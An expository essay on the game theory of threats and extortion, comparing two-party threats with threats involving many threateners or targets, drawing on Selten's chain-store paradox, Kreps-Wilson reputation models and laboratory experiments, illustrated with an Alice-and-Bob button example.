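# Threats in large populations compared with threats between two parties

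## Threats between two parties and the question of numbers

A threat is a declaration by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another party, the target, unless the target meets a demand. Game theorists have studied threats since the 1950s, mostly between two parties who deal only with each other. Many real threats involve more parties. A protection racket collects from every shop on a street, and a ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's computer files and charge for the key) has many possible victims and many rivals. Neighboring shopkeepers learn whether the racket set fire to the last shop that refused to pay, and rival gangs learn which victims pay.

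Writers disagree about whether these onlookers help the threatener. Some hold that other targets give a threatener a reason to follow through, and some that other threateners give a target a reason to refuse. Still others hold that extortion dies out in a large population because more cooperative behaviour spreads faster. All of them start from the two-party case and the puzzle of why anyone should believe a threat at all.

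In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), Branislav Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes. A deterrent threat aims to stop the target from doing something, such as invading a neighbour, and can stand for decades without anyone acting on it. A compellent threat aims to make the target do something, and it needs a deadline because otherwise the target can stall. Extortion is a compellent threat in which, as Tobias Baumann describes in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the threatener threatens to leave the target worse off than it would have been by default unless it hands over money or some other resource. In a trade, by contrast, both sides end up better off than by default.

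Much depends on the word "default", which Baumann admits is vague. He considers defining it as what the threatener would have done if it were simply looking after its own interests. He gives the awkward case of a law that punishes people for walking past an emergency. For a pure egoist who would have walked past, the law is technically extortion, yet most people benefit from it and think it legitimate.

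A threat is hard to believe because, once the target has refused, carrying it out usually harms the threatener and gains it nothing. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, called this a built-in implausibility. A target who thinks it through will refuse, and a threatener who expects a refusal has no reason to make the threat. Slantchev notes that promises have the opposite problem, since a promise is a burden to its maker when it works rather than when it fails.

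### Alice and Bob

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, also by Baumann, gives a small example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
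| Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Baumann takes three ratios from these payoffs:

- What Alice gains if Bob pays, divided by what she loses if she has to press the button: $1,000 / $500 = 2.
- What Bob loses by paying, divided by what he loses on top of that if he refuses and she presses: $1,000 / $9,000, or about 0.11.
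- The harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice: $10,000 / $500 = 20.

He expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1, and he thinks one unfavourable ratio is enough to spoil it. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, the first ratio would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, the second would rise to 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay, since paying would be nearly as bad for him as the button being pressed. He calls these heuristics and did not derive them from a model of how Alice and Bob would play. He also left open how credibility fits in.

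If D is the demand, H the harm and C the cost of inflicting it, the three ratios are D/C, D/(H − D) and H/C. The first condition requires D to exceed C, and the second requires D to be less than half of H, so Alice's demand has to lie between $500 and $5,000. If both conditions hold, H is more than twice C, so the third condition is redundant in this example. In Baumann's illustration of a bad third ratio, the button also destroys all of Alice's own money. This lowers the third ratio to 1, but it also lowers the first to 0.1, so the first condition fails too. The third condition can fail by itself only when the thing demanded is worth more than twice as much to the threatener as to the target, and in that case the threatener could just offer to buy it.

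Slantchev goes further and rejects the idea that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. He reworks the Cuban missile crisis so that the United States would lose 10 in a war and the Soviet Union 5. The Soviet Union still backs down, because it loses only 2 by doing so, and the size of the American loss doesn't affect its choice. He is right about the target's side of the calculation. But his Americans would lose 15 by giving way once the Soviets had run the blockade, so they would lose less by fighting, and their threat is credible from the start. For someone like Alice, who loses nothing by giving way, a large loss from carrying out the threat does matter, because it makes it harder to believe that she would do it.

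A simpler number for Bob's decision is the demand-to-harm ratio, which is the threatener's demand divided by the target's loss if the threat is carried out. Here it is $1,000 / $10,000, or 0.1. If Bob cares only about his average outcome, he should pay when he thinks the chance that Alice will carry out the threat is above 10 percent. Baumann's second condition amounts to a ratio below one half, which means Bob would pay if he thought Alice was as likely as not to carry out the threat. If Alice had to press the button whenever Bob refused, the threat would be worth making when his chance of paying was above one third, since she would gain $1,000 if he paid and lose $500 if he refused.

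Bob still has to estimate the chance that Alice will carry out her threat. If he works backwards from the last move, he sees that she will choose between losing $500 and losing nothing, so he puts the chance at zero and would refuse to pay even one dollar. Although all three of Baumann's ratios favour Alice, her threat fails unless something makes Bob think she might carry it out.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 in total and him $11,000 (Baumann lets Bob go into debt). The first ratio drops from 2 to 0.4 and the third from 20 to 4.4, so extortion no longer looks attractive. But once Alice has carried out her threat, Bob's money is already gone, and pressing his button only deepens his loss. His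 counterthreat therefore has the same credibility problem as her threat, although Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

### What makes a threat credible without an audience

In this section, a two-party encounter is one in which no one else observes the threat and the threat does not affect later dealings. The threatener has no reputation to protect, so the threat is credible only if a commitment removes the choice of whether to carry it out, or if the threatener has a temper that makes revenge worth the harm it brings them.

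Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit to lose if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or be irrational, as with Hitler). Alice could bind herself with a machine that presses the button at noon unless $1,000 has arrived. If Bob can verify the machine, he knows the threat is certain to be carried out unless he pays, so he pays.

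Slantchev uses a crisis game to show how a player can gain by giving up options. Two players choose whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, that player gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing happens. In the equilibrium Slantchev considers the reasonable one, each player escalates with a probability of 20 percent and loses 0.2 on average. But suppose one player first publicly gives up the option of yielding, so that it can only answer escalation with escalation. The other player would then lose 5 by escalating and only 1 by yielding, so it yields, and the player who gave up the option gains 1. A government can achieve a similar effect by delegating the decision to an agent who is less tempted to back down. Slantchev also points out that a threatener can reduce a threat that is too large to be believed by creating a risk of the harm instead of a certainty.

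Targets can also commit in advance to refusing. Baumann imagines two agents who can read each other's source code and so predict each other exactly. Perhaps the target never pays, and the threatener foresees this and makes no threat. Baumann finds it just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to following through, and that the target sees this and pays, so he sees no obvious solution. In a footnote to *Research priorities for preventing threats*, he sketches an argument that perfect predictors would never inflict the harm, because a threatener who foresees payment has no need to and one who foresees refusal makes no threat. A reader replied that a threatener might commit to threatening without looking at the other's code. If the target has likewise committed, without looking, to refusing, the harm happens and both lose.

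Most people have no such machinery, but they do get angry. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* describes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Proposers saw a written demand and a film clip of the responder's face. When the responder demanded 70 percent of the money, which made the threat to reject a smaller offer hard to believe, proposers offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral.

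A desire for revenge can also make a threat credible over a longer period. In *Hold-Up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen studied investments that one partner makes and the other can then exploit because no contract fully protects them. If people want to retaliate for bad treatment, the threat of revenge becomes credible and the investor is safer. In both the analysis and the experiment, this happened only when the investor had the right to control the proceeds, and so had a means of taking revenge.

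### An experiment with communicated threats

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) reports the most detailed test of threats between strangers. In the basic game, two players divide at most $20. In one version, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or give up his $3 to punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If both cared only about money, he would accept and she would grab, whatever he had said beforehand.

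In their theory, threats work through expectations. A player's frustration is the gap between the payoff he expected and the best he can still get, and a frustrated player is willing to give up money to hurt the other. Suppose the second player expected $13 and can now get no more than $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him, where θ measures how prone he is to anger, and punishing is worth zero. He therefore punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018, so even a slight tendency to anger is enough. If he had expected the first player to grab all along, he would feel no frustration and would take the $3. A threat matters because a player who sends one and thinks the other believes it now expects to get his way. If she grabs anyway, he is angrier than if he had kept quiet.

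Dufwenberg and colleagues ran 16 sessions with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. Each participant kept one role for 20 rounds and was paired at random each round. The cost of punishing varied from $1 to $5. In a longer version of the game, the first player had to grab twice before the second could respond. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a free-form message of up to 140 characters. They could send it before the first move in the short game and after the first grab in the long one.

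First players shared 41 percent of the time without messages and 58 percent with them. A little over half of the messages contained a threat to punish.

| | After a threat | After any other message |
|---|---|---|
| First player shares, short game | 66% | 46% |
| First player shares, long game | 55% | 34% |
| Second player punishes a grab, short game | 43% | 18% |
| Second player punishes a grab, long game | 43% | 23% |

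People did carry out threats at their own expense, and they punished much more often after threatening than without having threatened. But they carried out only 43 percent of the threats that were defied. A first player who cared only about average earnings should have shared only if she thought the chance of punishment was above 53 to 67 percent, depending on the stakes, and the actual rate was lower than that. First players seem to have feared punishment too much. In the short game with messages, they put the chance of punishment at 60 percent on average, while second players reported a planned chance of 45 percent. Without messages the figures were 41 and 38 percent, so messages raised first players' estimate by 19 points and second players' planned chance by only 7.

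There are some reasons for caution. Second players chose whether to threaten, and those who threatened more also described themselves as readier to punish unfair offers, so part of the difference in the table reflects who makes threats. The random comparison between sessions with and without messages shows a clear effect on sharing but none on how often second players punished a grab (30 percent in both), although their stated plans to punish went up. Each session had seven to ten pairs and 20 rounds, so the same people met more than once, although they could not recognise each other. The paper is still a draft, a later version of *Threats* (2019).

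The larger limit here is that these are deterrent threats. The second player is protecting a share that the first player proposes to take, whereas an extortionist demands something he had no claim to. The theory applies equally to both, because frustration depends on what a person expected, not on what he was owed. An extortionist who was confident of payment should therefore be furious at a refusal. That may well be true, but the experiment did not test it.

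### From two parties to many

A conflict between two parties is no longer strictly a two-party encounter once they expect to meet again, because each also judges from the current crisis how the other will act in the next. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote about American promises to defend distant places during the Cold War. He argued that by giving way in one of them, the United States stood to lose the Soviet belief that it would do elsewhere, and later, what it insisted it would do now.

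A threat has more effects when outsiders are watching, and some of them conflict. Baumann points out that a target that pays $10,000 may lose far more than that if the payment encourages others to threaten it. A threatener that follows through looks ruthless, which makes its next threat more credible but also puts off potential trading partners. Baumann guesses that in most cases the signal harms the threatener overall, though he says this is far from clear. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, he poses the open question of what further dynamics appear in a large population of potential threateners and targets, compared with a threat between two agents.

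Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, offered an answer in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. He defines extortion as "give me something I want or I'll hurt you" and brinksmanship as "offer me something I want, or I'll blow up our deal", where the harm to the other side is the loss of the deal. Carrying out either threat may also leave the threatener worse off. Armstrong sees essentially no difference between extortion and brinksmanship when there are only two parties.

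He distinguishes the extortionist from the negotiator by how onlookers respond. Suppose an extortionist has twenty targets and one resists. Burning down that target's shop shows the other nineteen that the threat is real, so the extortionist may even want somebody to resist. At Alice's prices, pressing the button once would cost $500 and secure $19,000 if it persuaded everyone else to pay. Economists call a closely related argument the chain-store model. By contrast, suppose a negotiator has twenty possible business partners and wrecks a deal with one because the terms were not generous enough. The other nineteen learn that the negotiator is a bad person to deal with, and they offer less or stay away.

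Not all readers of the post accepted the distinction, and one raised the case of a retailer so large that its suppliers cannot do without it. Refusing to buy from them is formally just declining a deal, yet a reputation for harshness could help such a buyer. Armstrong answered that this is closer to extortion, because the suppliers cannot stay away. That seems right, and it shows that the distinction depends on whether the people who hear of a fearsome reputation can leave. If they can, the reputation backfires instead of helping.

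Armstrong then let the number of threateners, n, and the number of targets, m, vary separately. His predictions for extortion are these:

| | One target (m = 1) | Many targets (m large) |
|---|---|---|
| **One threatener (n = 1)** | The outcome depends on how credible the two find each other's threats, and there is no best way to behave. | Extortion is effective and hard to resist, because punishing one target keeps the rest in line. |
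| **Many threateners (n large)** | The target should refuse even at great cost, because giving in invites others, and no threatener has other targets to impress. | The incentives are hard to work out, and several different patterns of behaviour could each be fairly stable. |

He expects brinksmanship to fail everywhere except in the top left cell, where it is the same thing as extortion.

The grid is a set of conjectures that Armstrong reached by informal reasoning, without a model or data. He assumed that every threatener can threaten every target in roughly the same way and that onlookers see how each encounter ends. His example of many threateners facing one target is a government that will not negotiate with terrorists. There are many governments, however, and according to Baumann the major Western powers all signed a G8 commitment to pay no ransoms, but only the United States and Britain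 have kept it. Terrorists can therefore choose whose citizens to seize, so the example may belong one cell to the right, where Armstrong makes no firm prediction.

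## The view that other targets make a threat more credible

The case for this view starts from Armstrong's extortionist, who punishes one of twenty targets to make the others comply. Armstrong concluded that a policy of refusal that would protect a lone target may fail to protect one of many. Suppose a shopkeeper has proved that he will never pay, on principle. If he is the racketeer's only target, burning his shop gains the racketeer nothing, but if nineteen others are watching, the racketeer may burn it anyway as a warning to them.

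This view is plausible, but it has the same problem as Alice's threat against Bob. When the time comes, the threatener has to prefer carrying out the threat, and that requires the onlookers to learn something from seeing it carried out. In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten published an argument that they would learn nothing, even if there were a great many of them.

### Selten's chain-store paradox

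Selten imagined a chain store that operates in many separate markets, each with one rival who might open a shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each sees what happened to those before. If a rival enters, the chain can either share the market or start a price war, which costs both sides money. The chain would most like the rival to stay out, but if the rival enters, it would rather share than fight. The rival wants to enter if the chain will share and stay out if it will fight. Extortion has the same structure. A rival who stays out is like a target who pays, a rival who enters is like a target who refuses, and the price war is like the threatened harm.

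Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, restate the argument, which works backwards from the last market. Once the last rival has entered, the chain has no one left to deter, so it shares the market. The last rival foresees this and enters, whatever the chain did before. In the second-to-last market, the only reason to fight would be to deter the last rival, who will enter anyway, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

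If twenty people in Bob's position face Alice in turn, the argument implies that all twenty refuse and that she never presses the button. She collects nothing, as she would from Bob alone. Milgrom and Roberts point out how strange it is that, even if the chain had somehow fought every rival so far, the next one would still be certain that the chain wouldn't fight. By their account, Selten called the result a paradox because he found it more natural to expect the chain to fight early on and share the market only near the end.

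The argument needs a last target. Milgrom and Roberts show that if there is no last rival, a threat to fight rivals can be credible without any further assumption, although many other patterns of behaviour are then equally stable. The argument also needs Alice's preferences to be what game theorists call common knowledge, which is rarely true of real threateners. Every target must be certain that Alice would rather not press the button, certain that the other targets are certain of it, and so on without end.

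### A small doubt about the threatener

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's finite line of rivals but made the rivals uncertain about the chain's motives. Each rival starts out thinking there is a small chance that the chain gains from fighting, perhaps because its owner enjoys being tough. A chain of this kind always fights and is called a committed type. The chain knows its own type, but the rivals can judge only from its record. An ordinary threatener, here, is one who loses by carrying out a threat and does so only for a later gain.

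The targets revise their beliefs as they observe earlier encounters. If a target pays, the others learn nothing, because the threatener never had to choose whether to carry out the threat. If a target refuses and the threatener backs down, everyone knows that she is ordinary, since a committed type would never back down. Selten's argument then applies to the remaining targets, who all refuse. If she carries out the threat, the probability they assign to her being committed rises or stays the same.

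The last target knows that an ordinary threatener would back down, so if it refuses, it suffers harm only if the threatener is committed. It therefore pays if *p*, the probability it assigns to her being committed, is above *r*, the ratio of the demand to the harm.

Now suppose that two targets are left, *p* is below *r*, and the first of them refuses. An ordinary threatener must then be unpredictable. If she always backed down, carrying out the threat would prove that she was committed and the last target would pay, so she would do better to carry it out (assuming that she gains more from the payment than she loses by carrying out the threat). If she always carried it out, the last target would learn nothing from it and would refuse, so she would do better to back down. She therefore carries out the threat just often enough that, when she does, the last target's belief that she is committed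 rises to exactly *r*, at which point the target is indifferent between paying and refusing.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives the overall chance of harm. After the threatener carries out a threat, the new belief equals *p* divided by the chance, judged beforehand, that they would do so. For the new belief to equal *r*, that chance must be *p*/*r*. The first of the two targets pays if this chance is above *r*, which means that *p* is above *r*².

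With three targets left, a carried-out threat has to lift the belief to *r*², so the chance of harm is *p*/*r*², and the target pays if *p* is above *r*³. In general, with *n* targets left, the one whose turn it is pays if

*p* > *r*ⁿ.

When *p* is already at or above *r*ⁿ⁻¹, the ordinary threatener stops being unpredictable and carries out the threat every time.

Since *r* is below 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks quickly as the line of targets grows. If the line is long enough, any nonzero probability that the threatener is committed is enough to make a target give way. In Kreps and Wilson's example, *r* is one half, so a target with more than ten targets to go gives way even if it thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that the threatener is committed.

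Kreps and Wilson also show that, ties aside, this is the only reasonable outcome of their game, provided that targets never take a carried-out threat as a sign of weakness. Without that condition, stranger outcomes are possible. In one example, with two targets, a ratio of one half and a belief of two thirds, even a committed threatener doesn't carry out her threat against the first target, because the second would then conclude that she was probably ordinary. They reject this outcome as not very sensible, which seems right.

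### Twenty targets at Alice's prices

Kreps and Wilson did not work through a case like Alice's, but the dollar amounts in her case fit their formulas. The demand-to-harm ratio is still 0.1, and each $1,000 payment is twice the $500 that a press costs her. Suppose every target starts out thinking there is a 1 in 500 chance (0.002) that Alice is committed. If Bob were the only target, he would refuse, because 0.002 is far below 0.1. The table shows what happens when twenty such targets face her in turn and each sees how the earlier encounters ended.

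| Targets left, counting the one deciding | Belief above which it pays | Its belief that Alice is committed | Chance that she presses if it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 4 | 0.0001 or less | 0.002 | 100% | Pays |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 20% | Pays |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2% | Refuses |
| 1, if Alice has just backed down | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | Refuses |
| 1, if Alice has just pressed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | Pays half the time |

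The first eighteen targets pay, and Alice collects $18,000 without pressing the button. The nineteenth refuses. If Alice is ordinary, she then presses about 1.8 percent of the time and otherwise backs down. If she presses, the last target pays half the time, so on average she gets back the $500 that pressing cost her. She would have earned nothing from the same twenty people if their encounters with her had been unobserved.

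The first eighteen targets all pay without coming to believe that Alice is committed. Even the eighteenth thinks it 99.8 percent likely that she is an ordinary person who dislikes spending $500. The first seventeen pay because even an ordinary Alice would be certain to press while others are watching, and the eighteenth pays because she would have some reason to press.

Armstrong thought the extortionist might want somebody to resist, but in this model an early resister only costs the threatener money. If one of the first seventeen refused by mistake, Alice would press the button whether she was committed or ordinary, so the others would learn nothing from seeing her do it. She would end up with $16,500 instead of $18,000. Armstrong's account requires targets who are less sure what an ordinary threatener would do, or who doubt that the button works, and real shopkeepers may well be like that.

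The result is not very sensitive to the size of the doubt. If the targets thought there was only one chance in two million that Alice was committed, the first fourteen would still pay. Adding more targets helps her more, because the number who refuse at the end depends only on the belief and the ratio. With forty targets, the first thirty-eight pay. Kreps and Wilson show that as the line grows, the threatener's average takings per target approach the full demand if there is any doubt, and stay at zero if there is none.

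The size of the demand also matters. If Alice asked for $5,000, the ratio would be 0.5 and only the first twelve targets would pay, but she would collect $60,000, close to the most she could take from this line. At $9,000, even the first target would refuse. These figures assume that the targets' belief about her does not depend on how much she asks for. That is doubtful, since an unusually large demand might change that belief.

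Baumann's first condition is also less strict when other targets are watching. Alice would fail it if pressing the button cost her $5,000, and against a single target the condition seems right. Kreps and Wilson find that a long enough line of targets gives in even then, because carrying out the threat once at a loss can protect many later payments, although behaviour near the end of the line becomes more complicated.

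### Other sources of doubt

Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion independently by assuming a different kind of doubt. Their chain always loses money by fighting, but its rivals suspect that it may be following a fixed rule, either to fight every time or to share every time, instead of deciding case by case. The rivals also differ in what else they could do with their money, so a few would enter even if they expected a fight. A chain that does decide case by case fights these early entrants because giving way would encourage the others, and it becomes willing to share only as the markets run out.

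In extortion, those entrants correspond to targets who would rather suffer the harm than pay. Because of them, a threatener with a reputation to keep sometimes has to do real damage. But Milgrom and Roberts also found that as the rivals' suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that the chain actually fights, while the threat of a fight can still deter them. This makes the effect hard to detect from outside, because a street without fires may be one where nobody demands money or one where everybody pays.

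Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the theory with some business history. Government inquiries in the United States and Britain early in the twentieth century found that shipping lines had used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. When Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was the established brand, fierce price wars broke out in several local markets and may have helped to keep Folger's out of New York City. Milgrom and Roberts admit that it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines were trying to deter later entrants. A firm may also cut its prices simply to keep its customers, so these cases are consistent with the theory but do not test it.

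A threat can be credible even when every target knows that the threatener would rather not carry it out, if the threatener is unsure that they all know this. Wilson's (1987) survey, *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, describes a case with two rivals who both know that the incumbent would rather share than fight. The incumbent is not sure that the second rival knows this, so it may fight the first in case the second is still uncertain. Wilson notes that the incumbent could end up fighting even though it and the first rival both know that the fight will hurt them both, and the first rival knows that it will not deter the second. Similarly, two shopkeepers might both be sure that a racketeer takes no pleasure in arson, but the first would still have to pay if the racketeer thought that the second might be in doubt.

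Selten's conclusion has a serious problem as a guide to real threats, because a target who has worked out that the threatener is bluffing gains little from knowing this unless the threatener can also be sure that every later target has worked it out.

### When a reputation is worth keeping

The threatener has to care about later encounters. Kreps and Wilson consider one who values each encounter at a fixed fraction of the one before, either because she is impatient or because she may not be around for it. With Alice's payoffs, the critical fraction is one third. Below that, an ordinary Alice backs down the first time anyone refuses her, and a target pays only if it thinks the chance that she is committed is above 10 percent, just as Bob would. A racketeer who expects to be in prison by next month is in much the same position as one with a single target.

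The later encounters can also be with the same person. Kreps and Wilson state that their result is unchanged if the chain faces one rival twenty times instead of twenty rivals once each. A reader of Armstrong's post made a similar point about blackmail: someone who holds several compromising photographs of the same person can publish one to make the threat about the others credible. In this model, a threat is stronger when more later demands depend on the present one, which is usually because there are many onlookers.

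However, if the threatener is also unsure about the target, many separate targets are in one respect easier to coerce than a single target she threatens repeatedly. A target who will face her twenty times can gain by building a reputation for refusing, but someone she will threaten only once has little to gain from resisting.

Having a reputation to lose is also a burden. In the twenty-target example, if Alice lets one person off while ten others are still waiting, all ten refuse. Kreps and Wilson accept the criticism that they made reputation easy to destroy, and remark that it seems to be powerful because it is fragile. They also assume that every target sees every outcome correctly, which is a strong assumption for crimes that victims often keep secret.

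A more general objection is that the answer depends on what the targets are in doubt about. Alice receives eighteen payments because the targets suspect that she may be someone who always punishes refusal and never harms those who pay. If they suspected instead that she might press the button whether they paid or not, that suspicion would give them no reason to pay. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they added that game theory does not help in making that choice. Wilson's survey reports that others later proved something close to this for repeated games in general. The model therefore establishes that a small doubt can make other targets decisive, but whether it does so in a given case depends on what people suspect of the threatener.

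The doubt that the model requires is at least natural in extortion. Criminals try hard to look like people who always punish refusal, and victims have obvious reasons to wonder whether they are. A racketeer also needs to spare those who pay, or victims would have no reason to pay him.

### Targets who decide at the same time

In all of these models the targets come one after another, and the results depend heavily on this. Suppose instead that Alice sends her twenty demands on the same day, with all answers due at noon and no further dealings afterwards. When she decides whether to press any of the buttons, everyone has already paid or refused, so pressing one cannot influence anyone else's answer. Each of the twenty is then in Bob's position and refuses.

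Fudenberg and Kreps (1987), in *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, studied an incumbent who competes with several entrants at once. Each entrant deals only with the incumbent but watches all of the contests. They found conditions under which the incumbent's reputation dominates, as it does when the entrants come one at a time, and cases in which adding simultaneous entrants has a very different effect.

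In a drawn-out standoff, other targets could make a threat either more or less credible. If Alice faces twenty targets at once for several weeks, letting one off reveals to the other nineteen that she is ordinary, so she cannot settle with the stubborn ones and keep up the pressure on the rest. She must either hold out against all of them, enduring every standoff, or give up on them all. The prospect of losing everything makes her readier to hold out, but the more targets there are, the more likely it is that some will never give way, however long she lasts.

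Fudenberg and Kreps also concluded that even when an incumbent's reputation dominates play, the incumbent is not necessarily better off than if each entrant could see only its own contest. This counts against the simple view, and it holds whether the incumbent faces entrants one after another or all at once. The right comparison is between the same threatener with and without onlookers, starting from the same beliefs about her.

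Alice's prices can illustrate how onlookers might hurt her, although the example is not theirs. Suppose each target already thinks there is a 15 percent chance that she is committed. This is above the ratio of 0.1, so an ordinary target would pay even if nobody else were watching. Suppose also that five of the twenty targets are committed never to pay, and that Alice cannot tell beforehand which five.

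- If nobody sees anyone else's encounter, she collects $1,000 from each of the other fifteen and quietly drops her threats against the five, which leaves her with $15,000.
- If everybody watches, dropping a threat would cost her the payments still to come. If she presses the button on all five, she is left with $12,500.

The onlookers bring in no extra money here, because the fifteen would have paid anyway, and they force her into five fights she would rather have avoided. With the original belief of 0.002, the onlookers helped her, because nobody would have paid without an audience. Other targets therefore help a threatener whom people would otherwise disbelieve, but one they already fear may prefer to deal with them in private.

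A threatener may also be able to choose between confronting targets one at a time and all at once. In *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals*, Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus analysed this choice for a challenger who knows its own strength and faces several rivals who don't. They found that the better choice depends on how different the players are. The strength of later rivals affects how much the challenger wants to make an impression, while the strength of current rivals affects how far it goes to make one and how much it gives up in doing so. Their contests do not involve threats, but a racketeer deciding whose shop to visit first has a similar problem, because he wants an example that is easy to make and that the more valuable targets will notice.

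### Targets who look ahead

Each of the twenty people in Alice's line meets her once and does whatever leaves them best off, given what they expect her to do. Shopkeepers who pay a racketeer every month are different because they and the racketeer will both still be there next year. In *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, Ghosh examines a dominant player facing long-lived opponents like these. Earlier work had shown that a sufficiently patient dominant player with a single opponent can use the opponent's small doubt about its type to secure nearly the best payoff it could hope for. Ghosh finds that several long-lived opponents can severely restrict the dominant player.

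Patience alone is not enough for a target to resist a threat. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single target that faces the same threat twenty times gives way just as early as twenty separate targets, because it would learn nothing from an early refusal and would certainly be harmed.

One explanation for the difference is that several patient targets deal with each other as well as with the threatener. A reputation for punishing refusal works only if the target does what is best for itself in the present encounter. A shopkeeper who will stay on the same street for years may refuse to pay and accept a fire today if he expects his neighbours to help him rebuild, or to shun him if he pays. Someone who is passing through, or who cares only about this month, has no such reason to hold out, and neither does a lone target, however patient, because he has no neighbours to reward or punish him.

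This limits how far the chain-store argument applies to protection rackets, where the targets are neighbors who face repeated demands. The argument fits better when the targets are strangers who each expect a single demand, as ransomware victims usually are. Such targets can hear what happened to earlier victims but have little to offer one another.

### Experiments

The laboratory evidence on these models is mixed. In an early experiment, Isaac and Smith (1985) looked for predatory pricing in conditions where theory suggested it should appear, and did not find it. Wilson, who had helped build the theory, cited this result as evidence against it.

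Tingley and Walter's later experiments, reported in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, bear more directly on the number of targets. People played a repeated entry-deterrence game in the laboratory for real rewards. The experiments varied the number of entrants, which in theory changes how much a reputation is worth. Subjects generally did build reputations and benefited from doing so, but some did not respond to the changed incentives as the model predicted. So people do seem to understand that fighting now can be worth it to avoid trouble later. There is weaker evidence that they adjust for the number of opponents still to come, as this view requires.

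The models need only a tiny doubt about whether the threatener is committed, but people's doubts are probably large, which is another reason to expect real behaviour to differ from the twenty-target example. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, anonymous strangers carried out 43 percent of the threats that others defied. If Bob thought Alice was that likely to press the button, he should pay her $1,000 even with nobody watching, and an audience could not make him more willing to pay.

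Onlookers would matter only for larger demands. If Alice asked for $6,000, the ratio would be 0.6 and a lone target with a belief of 0.43 would refuse. With one more target waiting, the threshold falls to 0.36 and the first one pays. This is a rough guide, because those were deterrent threats, and a person who punishes in one round out of anger may not do so in the next, whereas a committed type would. But it suggests that other targets mainly increase how much a threatener can demand, and have less effect on whether anyone believes the threat.

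### One threatener at a time

This argument assumes a single threatener whose record everybody follows. Kreps and Wilson mention an alternative in which incumbents and entrants are drawn from two populations and paired at random each round, but say they did not analyse it. That would be closer to a world with many criminals and many victims, where a target who hears of an arson attack also has to work out who was responsible.

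A reputation for fierceness may also be worth less when others can acquire it too. *All-in Fighting*, by Barbieri and Serena, models a series of battles in which each player may be rational or may be bound to fight all-out. Rational players fight all-out in the early battles to appear bound to do so, but a rational player gains from this only if nobody else has the same reputation.

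## The view that many threateners make refusal the best policy

If a target faces many threateners, paying one of them may cost it more in later demands than in the payment itself, because the others learn that it pays. The argument dates back at least to a speech from Thucydides, quoted in Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004), in which Pericles warns the Athenians against accepting a Spartan ultimatum: "If you give in, you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand".

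Armstrong describes a case with many threateners, including Alice, and one target, Bob. Alice has no other target to impress, but everyone else who might threaten Bob sees what he does.

Refusing one threat deters later ones only if threateners judge a target by its past responses. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes a 1983 model in which terrorists estimate what a government will concede from what it has conceded before. A target can also commit itself in front of an audience, as Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. If Bob announces publicly that he will never pay, he would lose his credibility as well as the money by paying, so his refusal is easier to believe. Ellsberg describes the same method used by a threatener, who puts up a forfeit that he loses if he doesn't carry out the threat.

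Several extortionists may also threaten the same person at once. Baumann imagines a "threat auction", in which each tries to outbid the others with a larger threat. The target cannot satisfy them all, so someone may well carry out a threat. Baumann tentatively expects such auctions to work badly for the extortionists, because meeting every demand would take so much from the target that refusing looks better.

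Suppose five people each have a button like Alice's, and each demands $1,000 and is 10 percent likely to press if Bob refuses. Against one of them, Bob would be indifferent between paying and refusing. Paying all five would cost $5,000, while refusing them all would cost about $4,100 on average, because there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them presses, and a second press would do no further damage. Refusing is therefore the better choice, although Bob is much worse off than he was with one threatener.

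### Nine deterred threats against half a payment

Suppose Bob is certain that Alice will press the button if he refuses. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000, so refusing costs $9,000 more. Each later threat it deters saves him $1,000. He therefore saves money overall only if refusing once deters more than nine threats.

Alice needs much less. Pressing the button costs her $500 and a later payment brings her $1,000, so she breaks even if pressing raises one later target's chance of paying by 50 percentage points. The size of this difference depends on how much she demands.

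| Alice's demand | Later threats Bob must deter to break even | Later payments Alice must gain to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 19 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 9 | 0.5 |
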